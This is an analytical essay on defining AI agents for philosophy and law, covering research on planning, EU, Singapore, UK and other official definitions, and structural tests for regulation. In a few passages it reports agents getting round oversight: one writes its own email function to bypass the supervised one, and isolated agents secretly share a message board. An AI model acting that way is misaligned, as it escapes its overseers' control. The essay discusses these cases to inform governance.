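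*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* builds this into a definition of planning. A model plans if it contains a representation that causes a particular later word or idea and also shapes the preceding text to lead up to that word or idea. In one test, a model about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Among the Qwen-3 models tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones did this better, and those with 4 to 8 billion had only the beginnings of the mechanism. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

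*What's the Plan?* is more favourable to the original finding. It replaces Anthropic's elaborate tool with much simpler methods that can be applied to many models. It reports that, across the models tested, changing a model's activity could alter the rhyme it produced or its answer to a question. The two results are compatible, because a model can choose its last word early and still do little to prepare for it. The Qwen-3 models are small by current standards, so their limits may not apply to the largest systems.

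Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal patterns to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to settle whether a model has them, and that the study of models should start from behaviour. This is a fair objection to calling a pattern "the belief that it is raining", but it has less force against the Sokoban experiment, where the researchers trained the probes on what the network later did and judged every alteration by its effect on play.

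Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position. They think that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models also have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. The rhyme experiment fits this assessment well, because the model represents a word and works towards it for the length of a line, which is much less than keeping a goal through a day's work.

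### Training as a structuring cause

Dretske's historical condition concerns why an internal state came to cause one movement and not another. For the Sokoban network, part of the explanation is that reward during training strengthened whatever led to solved puzzles. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each saved version, they measured how well they could read its plans using the probes and how many more of 1,000 puzzles it solved when given extra time. The two measures rose together, which fits the idea that the patterns came to guide the network's moves because they carried useful information, but this is only a correlation.

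The patterns also differ from the state in Dretske's rat. That state indicated a tone, which sounded whether or not the rat pressed the bar. A pattern in the Sokoban network indicates what the network is about to do and helps to make it happen, so it could be a perfect indicator even if the plan had no chance of working. Reward would reinforce the pattern only if the route it marked led from a box to a target. Reward would therefore depend on the pattern's fit with the board, as the rat's reward depended on the tone.

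The main early phase of a language model's training has no reward of this kind. A training program compares the model's predictions with human-written text and adjusts the model's settings to make the actual next word more probable. A poet who has decided on "rabbit" will write words that lead up to it, so a state that indicates the coming rhyme helps the model predict those words too. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) more generally interprets prediction as inferring and applying the approximate intentions behind a text. If this is right, people's planning is part of the structuring cause of the model's planning. But children also learn to plan from people who plan, so this alone does not make the planning any less the model's own.

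The bigger problems are that the training program does the adjusting, much as the careful electrician chose among his strips, and that a network has no obvious equivalent of the rat's hunger. Training therefore meets the information part of Dretske's condition fairly well but, like Räz's program, leaves open whose purposes it served.

Companies also run many copies of a network that they trained once. A copy may resemble the moth that inherited its dive, since it received its connections from another network, but that original network acquired them through training, whereas the moth's ancestors never learned the dive. It would be strange if moving a file to another computer removed the network's control over its behaviour.

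Some accounts require a history that the system can still draw on. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agents as systems whose actions and goals depend on their accessible history, their adaptable repertoire of behaviour, and their environment. A memory file could supply some of this history after training has ended. Suppose the agent that repairs programs finds that someone has swapped its "save" and "restore" commands, and records this in the file. The note then changes which command the agent uses, and it exists because the commands were swapped, which is close to what Dretske asked for.

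## What official and industry definitions count as an AI agent, 2023 to 2026

Tests such as swapping an agent's commands or editing its memory file take time and access to the system, so a law has to say what it covers in words that a company can apply to its own product before anyone runs them. Legislators have mostly avoided defining agents, and existing laws generally cover them under broader terms, such as "AI system". *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven documents and reported at the end of March 2026 that no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI existed in major treaties, statutes or regulations. This does not rule out a definition in a less prominent law.

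### The EU's definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must have an explicit or implicit objective and infer from its input how to generate outputs for it, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may or may not adapt after deployment.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the AI Act's definition, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Autonomy here means some independence from human involvement, and the threshold is low. A system that needs a person to type in its input still counts as autonomous, provided nobody controls the output by hand or specifies it exactly. A digital thermostat would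 meet this threshold, since nobody decides each time whether to switch the heater on or off. A computer that plays one stored tune is a more doubtful case, because somebody specified every note.

The requirement to infer excludes much more. The Act's preamble rules out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission lists four groups of software that may fall outside the definition:

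- aids to mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up an established weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a fixed formula
- simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average

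The stated reason is that such systems may infer in a narrow way but have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. An ordinary thermostat presumably counts as basic data processing, since it follows a fixed rule that a person wrote. A thermostat that learns when a household turns down the dial might count as a simple predictor.

This test depends partly on how a system was built. The Commission says that a system can infer during development, by learning from data how to achieve an objective, and need not keep learning once in use. However, learning is neither sufficient nor necessary to pass the test. The guidelines exclude simple predictors because of their limited performance, even if those predictors technically use machine learning. They include early medical expert systems because those systems draw conclusions from rules, even though human experts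 supplied the rules.

The chess program fits this scheme badly. It would meet Hubinger and colleagues' internal-search criterion. The guidelines exclude it as a heuristic that has learned nothing from data, yet they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something an AI system. The Commission sensibly warns against applying the definition mechanically, but this does not settle whether the developer of such a program should consider it an AI system.

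The Act treats objectives in a way that is closer to a behavioural criterion. The Commission says one may deduce an implicit objective from a system's behaviour, so the system need not store a statement of its goal. This lets the definition include trained networks, but an observer could mistake a by-product for a goal, as with Dennett's chess program.

An overly broad definition probably matters less in the Act than in a law specifically about agents. The Act's duties depend mainly on further categories of use and risk, so most AI systems face no requirements under it.

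### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes agentic systems in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as those that can "plan across multiple steps" to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents. This would be circular if agents were left undefined, but IMDA adds that they usually plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

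IMDA explains planning by a language model as the ability to output a series of steps needed for a task, although its wording sounds like a stored-plan criterion. A tester can check for that ability by reading the output, without finding out whether the steps then direct what the system does. The framework concentrates on language models but acknowledges that other agents decide by deterministic rules, so the office robot with its library of plans might also qualify.

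IMDA separates the actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide among them, which it calls autonomy. The available actions depend mainly on the agent's tools, for example whether it can only read a database or also change it. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how much people are involved, which can range from approving every step to only checking the record afterwards.

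If an employee has to approve each payment made by a company's travel-booking agent, removing that step makes the agent more autonomous on this scale, even though its model, tools and proposed bookings stay the same. Autonomy in this sense depends on the arrangement between a system and the people around it, rather than on the system's behaviour alone or its internal structure or history. One might call this a supervision criterion. The EU uses "autonomy" in a similar way. Such a criterion is useful for deciding who should check a payment, but a system can work unsupervised without having much control over itself, as a heating timer does.

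In a January 2026 report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that developers create what industry calls agentic AI when they integrate language models or similar models with tools, databases, memory and ways of interacting with the world. This is an internal-structure criterion if the tools count as part of the system. It would exclude a chatbot with no tools and a robot that follows only hand-written rules. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO report is not formal guidance.

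The European Data Protection Supervisor describes agentic AI in *TechSonar*, a series that tries to anticipate trends in emerging technologies. According to Osmond and Jego, it describes agentic AI as pursuing complex goals without step-by-step instructions, using tools and keeping a persistent memory. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, so a single agent that repairs a program would be an "AI agent" but not "agentic AI".

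Other authorities list typical features or examples. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* reports that the February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority included perception, proactivity, planning and memory among the common characteristics of agents. *Agentic AI*, an explainer by the French authority, CNIL, gives robot vacuum cleaners and video-game characters as early examples of agents. If a programmer wrote a game character's whole decision tree, the character could be an agent in the French sense but fall outside the EU's definition of an AI system, so "AI agent" is not always the narrower term.

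In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) considered Singapore's framework the only formal one explicitly about agentic AI. Whether it was depends on what counts as a formal framework, because the government of New South Wales had published guidance on using AI agents in October 2025. According to Osmond and Jego, that guidance describes an agent as software that identifies tasks to achieve a goal, makes decisions, acts and adapts through learning.

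### Who decides the next step

Software companies often define an agent by which part of a program chooses what happens next. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes two examples from 2024. Anthropic defined agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. It contrasted them with workflows, in which prewritten code determines the steps. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said an agent uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning the order in which its parts run.

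A program that handles refund requests could be built as a workflow or as an agent. In a workflow, the code always has the model summarise the customer's message, looks up the order, then has the model draft a reply. In an agent, the model receives the message and a list of four tools, and after each result it chooses which tool to use next. Over five steps the agent could follow 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, whereas the workflow has one.

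An intermediate case is a program in which the model only sorts each message into "refund" or "complaint", and fixed code does the rest. LangChain's wording seems to include this program, because the model decides part of the control flow. Anthropic's wording probably does not, because the model does not control how the program handles the message after sorting it.

These are internal-structure criteria, but they concern the whole program, so applying them doesn't require interpreting the neural network. An engineer can usually see in the code whether the model's output selects the next step. Watching a single run is less reliable, because an agent might happen to take the same steps as a workflow.

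Companies don't all use this test. *Lost in Definition*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several leading firms' definitions on seven features: autonomy, dependence on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required, and they disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent. IBM and Amazon Web Services include simple reactive agents that follow strict rules, which might cover an ordinary thermostat.

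CSIS focuses mainly on military purchasing, where a request for "agentic capabilities" could get either a chatbot or a system that starts operations by itself. It recommends asking where a system fits into an organisation's work, what it may start without approval and who is responsible for the result. These good questions for a buyer are mostly about supervision and delegated authority.

### Degrees of agency in policy research

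In 2023 papers, Alan Chan and colleagues, and Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, treated agency as a matter of degree. Bent summarises the idea as ranking a system higher the better it adapts to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. Each paper used four dimensions, which for Chan and colleagues included long-term planning and how directly a system affects the world, and for Shavit and colleagues included goal complexity and the ability to carry out tasks independently. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) likewise proposed profiling agents for governance by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

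A scale can compare systems, but a rule that applies only to agents also needs a threshold. Bent proposes three minimum requirements. The system's actions must cause measurable, lasting changes in its environment. It must pursue goals by planning and acting over several steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. Systems that meet all three can then score higher or lower on five dimensions, including learning and how consistently they act over time.

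These requirements cover both behaviour and internal structure. The thermostat changes the room's temperature but does not plan, so it does not meet them, and neither does the chatbot that answers once. A language model agent could meet them, but perhaps only if its memory file persists between tasks.

Other policy work uses "agent" in its older legal sense of someone who acts for another person. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 papers on governing agentic AI and found both this approach and the one based on pursuing goals. Richard Whitt (2024), whom Bent cites, uses "agentiality" for the degree to which a system has actual authority to represent its user. A program that books a hotel in your name without permission may pursue goals just as well as one you asked to book it, but only the second has your authority, and you could not tell which one has it by inspecting the programs.

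The definitions sort roughly as follows. Several combine more than one kind of criterion.

| Definition | Status | What makes a system count | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as read by the European Commission | Binding law, with non-binding guidelines; defines "AI system" only | Some independence from people, and an ability to infer | Supervision, structure and history |
| IMDA | Voluntary framework | Planning and acting over several steps | Mainly behavioural, with a scale of supervision |
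| ICO | Report, not formal guidance | A language model or similar model joined to tools | Internal structure |
| EDPS, as Osmond and Jego report it | Report on technology trends | Coordination of several agents towards a complex goal | Internal structure and behaviour |
| New South Wales | Government guidance | Choosing tasks, acting and adapting to reach a goal | Behavioural |
| Anthropic and LangChain | Company definitions | The model directs the process or decides the control flow | Internal structure of the whole program |
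| Chan and colleagues; Shavit and colleagues | Research proposals | No threshold; degrees on four dimensions | Behavioural, with supervision |
| Bent | Research proposal | Lasting effects, planning over several steps and persistent state | Behavioural and structural |

### A survey that puts agency in the loop

Osmond and Jego think that most of the official definitions are technically wrong. They compared the eleven documents with published material from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, from which they also put together a definition of their own. They found four recurring errors:

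- Some definitions describe software in human terms. New South Wales, for example, says that agents perceive, reason and decide.
- Some require several cooperating agents, although one model with the right tools can cause the same harm.
- Some treat autonomy as a level on a scale, as the EU's does.
- Some say that an agent learns and remembers in use, although its model normally stays fixed and only receives stored text as part of its input.

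Osmond and Jego claim that agency lies in the execution loop, in which the surrounding program runs the model's commands and feeds back the results. They consider running in this loop different in kind from giving a single answer. In their view, even the most advanced model has no agency if people use it only to generate text, while a smaller, older model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database.

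The example is a good reason not to measure agency by a model's size or general ability, but it isn't a reason to reject levels of autonomy. Two agents can run the same loop while one pauses for approval at every command and the other runs 200 commands unchecked. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the command, and people can confirm all, some or none of an agent's commands.

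The other complaints vary in strength. A definition requiring several agents would indeed miss many systems, although the EDPS may only have been choosing a label. The point about memory is correct for the model alone, but less so for the model together with its stored notes. Predicting the next word doesn't rule out planning, since the model in the rhyming experiments did both.

The choice of documents is also open to dispute. The eleven "regulatory instruments and industry frameworks" include a bank's press release and an academic working paper. The survey relies on Singapore's general AI framework of 2020 and concludes that Singapore has no explicit definition of agentic AI, although IMDA had published one two months earlier. It also reports that the ICO acknowledges the lack of a legal definition, but cites a post by the law firm Slaughter and May, *ICO publishes report on agentic AI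 and its data privacy implications*, in which the statement reads as the firm's own.

The definition Osmond and Jego propose has some of the faults they criticise. It describes an agentic system as "planning", adapting its behaviour and needing "minimal human intervention", and it never mentions a loop. This may be because they drew it from developers, who use the same human vocabulary as the regulators. They fault a European Commission landscape report for treating software as a deliberating mind, but the report shares a phrase about setting goals and planning with the Google definition they cite as an authority.

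Their practical advice is more persuasive. They want regulators to examine the instructions, permissions and surrounding code that developers control, because these limit what an agent can do. Some regulators already do this. The ICO says that an agent's design, including the data and tools it can access, affects how data protection law applies, and IMDA tells organisations to restrict an agent's access to tools before they deploy it.

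## Whether an internal-structure test can define AI agents for governance

A law that requires developers to limit an agent's tools must also define which programs count as agents. An internal-structure test looks attractive because an inspector can read a program's code before anyone uses it. The philosophical objections to such tests still apply, but lawmakers need only a definition that picks out roughly the right products rather than a complete theory of agency.

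### What makes a legal definition usable

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) uses EU and US law to derive six requirements for legal definitions. A definition should include the cases that the regulation has reason to cover and exclude the rest. It should be precise enough to make clear whether a case is covered, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

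Some of these requirements have legal force. Needlessly broad rules can breach the EU's principle of proportionality, and vague ones can breach its principle of legal certainty or the US vagueness doctrine. Schuett treats practicability and flexibility as good legislative practice.

Over-inclusion means something slightly different in regulation than in philosophy. A philosopher objects to counting a thermostat as an agent because it doesn't seem to be one. For Schuett, a definition is over-inclusive only if it covers things that the regulation's objective gives no reason to regulate. A definition could therefore classify spiders and thermostats correctly and still be useless in law, or misclassify them without doing any harm.

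Schuett applied his requirements to definitions of AI and found them vague and far too broad. One of his examples was a game-playing program, which can achieve goals but clearly needs no regulation. He concluded that lawmakers should define a law's scope by the technical approach, application or capability that causes the risk, or preferably by some combination of these, instead of using the term "AI". For example, a rule might cover facial recognition systems that use supervised learning and are used for law enforcement.

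An internal-structure test is closest to what Schuett calls a technical approach. He thought such definitions were precise, understandable and practicable, but likely to include and exclude the wrong systems. He was also very unsure how well they would age.

### Four criteria and six systems

Whether a definition covers the right systems depends on the regulation's aim. Suppose a regulator wants to reduce harm from software that takes several consequential steps that nobody chose in advance or approved along the way. The table applies four structural criteria to six systems, and its last column shows which systems the regulator has reason to cover.

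| System | Stored plan | Repeated loop with tools | Model decides the next step | Internal search or represented goal | Within the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, only a target | Yes, if a heater is a tool | No | A target, but no search | No |
| Office script with forty fixed steps | Yes, very clearly | Tools, but no loop | No | No | No |
| Chatbot answering once | Perhaps, for a line or so of text | No | No, since it only gives a reply | Unclear | No |
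| Coding agent in a loop | Often, in a text file | Yes | Yes | A written task; search unclear | Yes |
| Trained game-player that does not search | Perhaps none | A loop, with moves instead of tools | Yes, if any trained network counts | No search, and perhaps no represented goal | No |
| Group of agents sharing messages | Perhaps, spread across the messages | Yes, for each member | Yes for each member, but no single model decides for the group | Unclear | Yes |

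The office script might send out a firm's monthly invoices in forty steps, from opening a spreadsheet to emailing a summary to the manager. You can print this plan, count its steps and change any one of them, so it is the clearest stored plan in the table. But the script cannot check whether the plan still makes sense. If somebody inserts a column in the spreadsheet, the script will copy postcodes into the space for amounts and send the invoices anyway.

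The game-player might have no plan. A network like the one in AlphaGo can play well by reacting to each position, without containing anything that corresponds to its next five moves. The game-player might instead contain plans that nobody programmed, as the Sokoban network did, but it took a series of experiments to find that network's plans. A stored-plan test would therefore certainly cover the script, but a court might need similar experiments to classify the game-player. The coding agent's status could depend on whether its developer has it write a to-do list, which seems a poor basis for legal duties.

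The loop test correctly excludes the chatbot and includes the coding agent, but it also includes simple loops that don't need a new law. For example, if the invoice script tries again ten minutes after the mail server rejects a message, it uses a tool, receives a result and acts on that result. So the test seems to need the further condition that a model chooses the next step.

Several software companies already use that condition as their whole test. It excludes the thermostat and every version of the invoice script. If "model" means any trained network, the test includes the game-player. If "model" means only a language model, the test excludes the game-player and also a delivery robot that steers with another kind of network, which the regulator probably wants to cover. Neither wording covers a warehouse robot that picks its next step from a library of hand-written plans, even one heavy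 enough to hurt someone.

Internal search is a poor test for defining AI agents. A car's navigation software passes easily because it compares many routes by an explicit objective, travel time, even though a person does the driving. Researchers don't yet know whether the coding agent's model searches in this sense, so the test is hardly practical.

The next-step criterion fits best here, partly because of the aim chosen. A regulator who worries about choices that nobody made in advance will favour a test of what makes the choices. If the aim were instead to stop unapproved payments, the rule would need to cover the invoice script as soon as it could pay a bill.

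### Checking structure before deployment

A good reason to prefer a test of internal structure to a test of behaviour is that harmful behaviour can be rare. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files in one task out of every 1,000, a tester who runs 200 tasks has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of never seeing it. An inspector who reads the code can see at once that the agent has permission to delete files, without putting any files at risk.

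An internal-structure test also covers incompetent systems. A coding agent that usually breaks the program it is repairing has the same loop and tools as a good one. Schuett points out that definitions of AI based on achieving goals would leave out a self-driving car that can't reliably identify pedestrians, although such a car is plainly dangerous.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried out this kind of inspection. They read the surrounding program, not the model, and they did not run any of the agents. By autonomy they meant the ability to put decisions into effect without human oversight. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

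- the actions it can take, from conversation only to running any code it writes
- its environment, from tight limits on memory and internet access to free use of both the internet and the host computer
- how its agents interact, from a fixed order to an exchange with no set end
- whether it consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never
- how well people can see what it is doing, from clear displays to no logs at all

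Much of this involves finding particular settings. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a result for each. Eight applications received the higher score for actions, seven for human input, and three for unbounded interaction. None received it for lacking logs.

To see how far the three raters agreed, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

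κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Overall κ was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial. It was 0.67 for interaction between agents and 0.65 for human input, but only 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions.

The low agreement on actions matters because a regulator needs to know what an agent can do, but it may be partly an effect of the sample. When eight applications out of ten get the same score, raters will often agree by chance, and κ discounts that agreement. If the individual scores had the same spread as the final ones, chance agreement on actions would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a κ of 0.30 would mean that pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for interaction gives about 80%. The two attributes may be about equally easy to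 score, and a more varied set of applications would help to test this. But Cihon and colleagues also point out that actions are hard to judge because developers add their own tools or bring in other frameworks.

The human-input score has a different weakness. An application can consult a person through one agent while its other agents work without asking anybody, and two of the ten applications did roughly this. Cihon and colleagues also ask how to compare an agent that needs approval for every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information, a comparison that can't be made from the setting alone.

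Code inspection also misses behaviour that depends on the model or on use, such as how an agent adapts to a user's replies or what it does only in complicated surroundings. Cihon and colleagues piloted the method on one framework and left for later work a comparison of the scores with what the applications do when running. The method grades the autonomy of programs that people already regard as agents, and does not set the point at which a program becomes one. Still, the pilot suggests that a few people can read a program and largely agree about features that matter.

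### Objections and replies

One objection is that an inspector may look for an agent's plan in the wrong place. The plan may be in the network's settings, in a text file that changes every hour, or in another system altogether. A coding agent might fetch its task list each morning from another company's project-management website, in which case its own code would not contain the plan.

This objection is decisive against a stored-plan test but weak against the next-step test, which requires an inspector to find only the place where a model's output becomes a command that runs, not a plan. The code there can show her that a system is an agent, but not how capable it is, because it doesn't reveal how good the model is.

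Developers can also rearrange the parts. A firm could sell a script with forty fixed steps in which step 17 repeatedly sends the situation to a language model and runs whatever command it returns, until the model replies "done". Step 17 is a complete agent, even though the other 39 steps are harmless. Or one company could host the model while another supplies the loop, so that neither sells an agent. CSIS notes that vendors already benefit from loose labels, because calling basic automation an "agent" helps to sell it and calling a powerful tool an "assistant" helps to avoid scrutiny.

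The natural reply is to define an agent by how its parts are connected, regardless of who owns them. A system would count as an agent if a model's output selects actions that run without prior approval, and whoever connected the parts would bear the duties. This definition suits a case that Osmond and Jego raise against the EU AI Act, which divides duties between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. They think the Act gives no clear way to assign liability if a deployer takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Under this definition, the deployer would bear the duties because they made the agent by connecting its parts.

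Two ways around the test remain. First, a company can add an approval step that provides little oversight. An employee who must approve 200 commands an hour has 18 seconds for each, and the code looks the same whether she reads them or not. Second, the agent can change its own structure. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the one its developers supervise. An inspection before deployment would not cover that function, although Kaptein and colleagues add that most agents in companies can't yet run code so freely.

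A more serious objection is that harm depends on a system's permissions and effects, regardless of which part of the program picks the next step. A script that can pay every supplier may lose a firm more money than a coding agent that can access only a test folder. But an inspector can check permissions too, so a rule could follow Schuett's advice to combine several elements. It could cover systems that carry out a model's chosen actions without approval and can also move money, change other people's records or operate machinery.

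Kaptein and colleagues think that checking permissions isn't enough, because the violations that organisations worry about are properties of sequences. Reading a customer database may be harmless and so may sending an email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider may leak the data. An agent with 12 tools can use them in 12^10 sequences of ten steps, or about 62 billion, and nobody can inspect them all beforehand. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want software outside the agent to check each step just before it runs, using a rule of this form, where p is the probability of a violation:

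p = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

For an email to an outsider, p might be 0.01 if the agent has read only public web pages and 0.9 if it has read customer records. The software could block anything above 0.5. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well anyone could estimate such numbers.

However, this argument is about how to supervise agents, not which systems are agents. The same paper defines an agent structurally, as a system in which a language model determines which actions to take, how many, and in what order while the task is running. A law could use that structure to decide which systems need run-time checks, and rely on the checks to catch harmful sequences of actions.

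Flexibility is harder to defend. The loop now usually sits in a separate program that an engineer can read, and the model is usually a language model. Either could change, and a definition that mentions them would then be outdated. A definition based on a trained model and the actions its output selects should last longer, because any agent has to act on something.

### Where one agent ends

All these replies assume that the inspector knows which system to inspect. The model alone has no loop, the model with its surrounding program has one, and several such systems may have a further loop running between them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, published by METR) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to share a message board and divided up work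 there. Together they reached milestones that the investigators think even a single long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached.

A test of the intended design would have classified each of those agents correctly but missed the group. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. But presumably not every group whose members exchange messages is organised enough, and a court would struggle to decide which groups are.

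Regulators may not have to decide whether a group of connected AI agents is one agent or several. Environmental rules can limit the total smoke from a factory without settling whether its five chimneys count as one polluter or five. Similarly, a rule could make a company answer for all the agents it runs together, because the company can cut the connections between them. This approach draws the boundary around what one party controls, so it works less well when agents that belong to different companies exchange messages.

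CSIS would draw a wider boundary still. It contrasts the view that agency is a feature of a bounded technical system with a relational view, on which agency comes from how technology, people and institutions fit together. On the relational view, someone assessing a military planning tool also has to find out whether junior officers feel able to question its recommendations. This is probably right about the risk, but it gives up the main advantage of a structural test, because an assessor can't learn from the code whether officers feel able to do so. CSIS still uses the narrower view for tasks such as checking a model's technical performance.

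### Profiles, levels and purposes

Chai and Railton avoid a yes-or-no answer by describing each system with a profile of seven capacities: representing its surroundings, its own state and its options; having goals; estimating the value of each option; choosing between options; planning and monitoring itself; learning when results differ from its expectations; and doing all this more or less independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and turn itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as people keep their limitations in mind.

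A profile gives a much better description than a single label, but it isn't yet a legal definition. Even with three grades for each of the seven capacities, there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible profiles, and lawmakers would have to say which ones create duties. Some capacities are also hard to measure. For example, an inspector can't read a coding agent's expectations directly from its code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's shorter profile, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), at least does not require mental states like a person's, so courts would avoid one kind of dispute.

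*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) objects to treating agency as a sum of components. A program may have a model, memory, tools and a feedback loop, and still work through its steps regardless of the user's situation. Ferreira argues that agency depends on how five elements are organised: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters at the moment. If any of them is wholly missing, the system isn't an agent. This may be a good account of a useful assistant, but as a legal threshold it could exempt a system from the rules because it is careless, as with the car that can't identify pedestrians.

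Levels of autonomy are easier to apply. In 2025, Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs a coding agent's work throughout, an approver steps in only when the agent needs permission, and an observer watches and can stop it. Schuett notes that US and EU policy makers adopted a similar scale, the car industry's levels of driving automation.

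But a car's level depends mostly on the car, whereas a customer can change an agent's level with one setting. Switching AutoGen's human-input setting from "always" to "never", for example, may take the user from approving every step to merely observing. A developer can't know in advance which level each customer will choose. A rule could use the highest level a product allows, but many coding agents would then count as fully autonomous even if most customers supervised them closely.

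At the May 2026 symposium in Canada, Jeff Sebo suggested dropping the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents. According to Facal, he distinguished minimal agency, which involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptation; intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise beliefs and desires in light of reasons. Which capacities matter depends on the moral or conceptual question. Beliefs and desires have more to do with moral status and responsibility than goal-directed behaviour alone.

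Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a similar approach to law. They separate legal status from attribution and governance, and use existing doctrines, such as an employer's liability for employees, to attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies. They also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular doctrine.

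Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's records. Whether the developer should have tested the agent before selling it can depend on the agent's internal structure, because the developer needs to know whether to test before anything goes wrong. Who pays for the loss depends more on who gave the agent its permissions and whom it was working for. If the customer alleges deliberate destruction, the court will need evidence of what the agent did over time and how its actions related to its task. Whether shutting the agent down afterwards wrongs it depends on capacities that are irrelevant to the customer's claim.

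A drawback of using different criteria for different purposes is that the same product could be an agent under one statute and not under another. Courts already manage similar differences in other areas. In 1893, the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for the purpose of import duties, although botanists call them fruit. Legislators could also avoid much of the confusion by leaving out the word "agent", as Schuett recommended for "AI", and instead naming the structure, permissions and uses that bring a system within a statute's scope.
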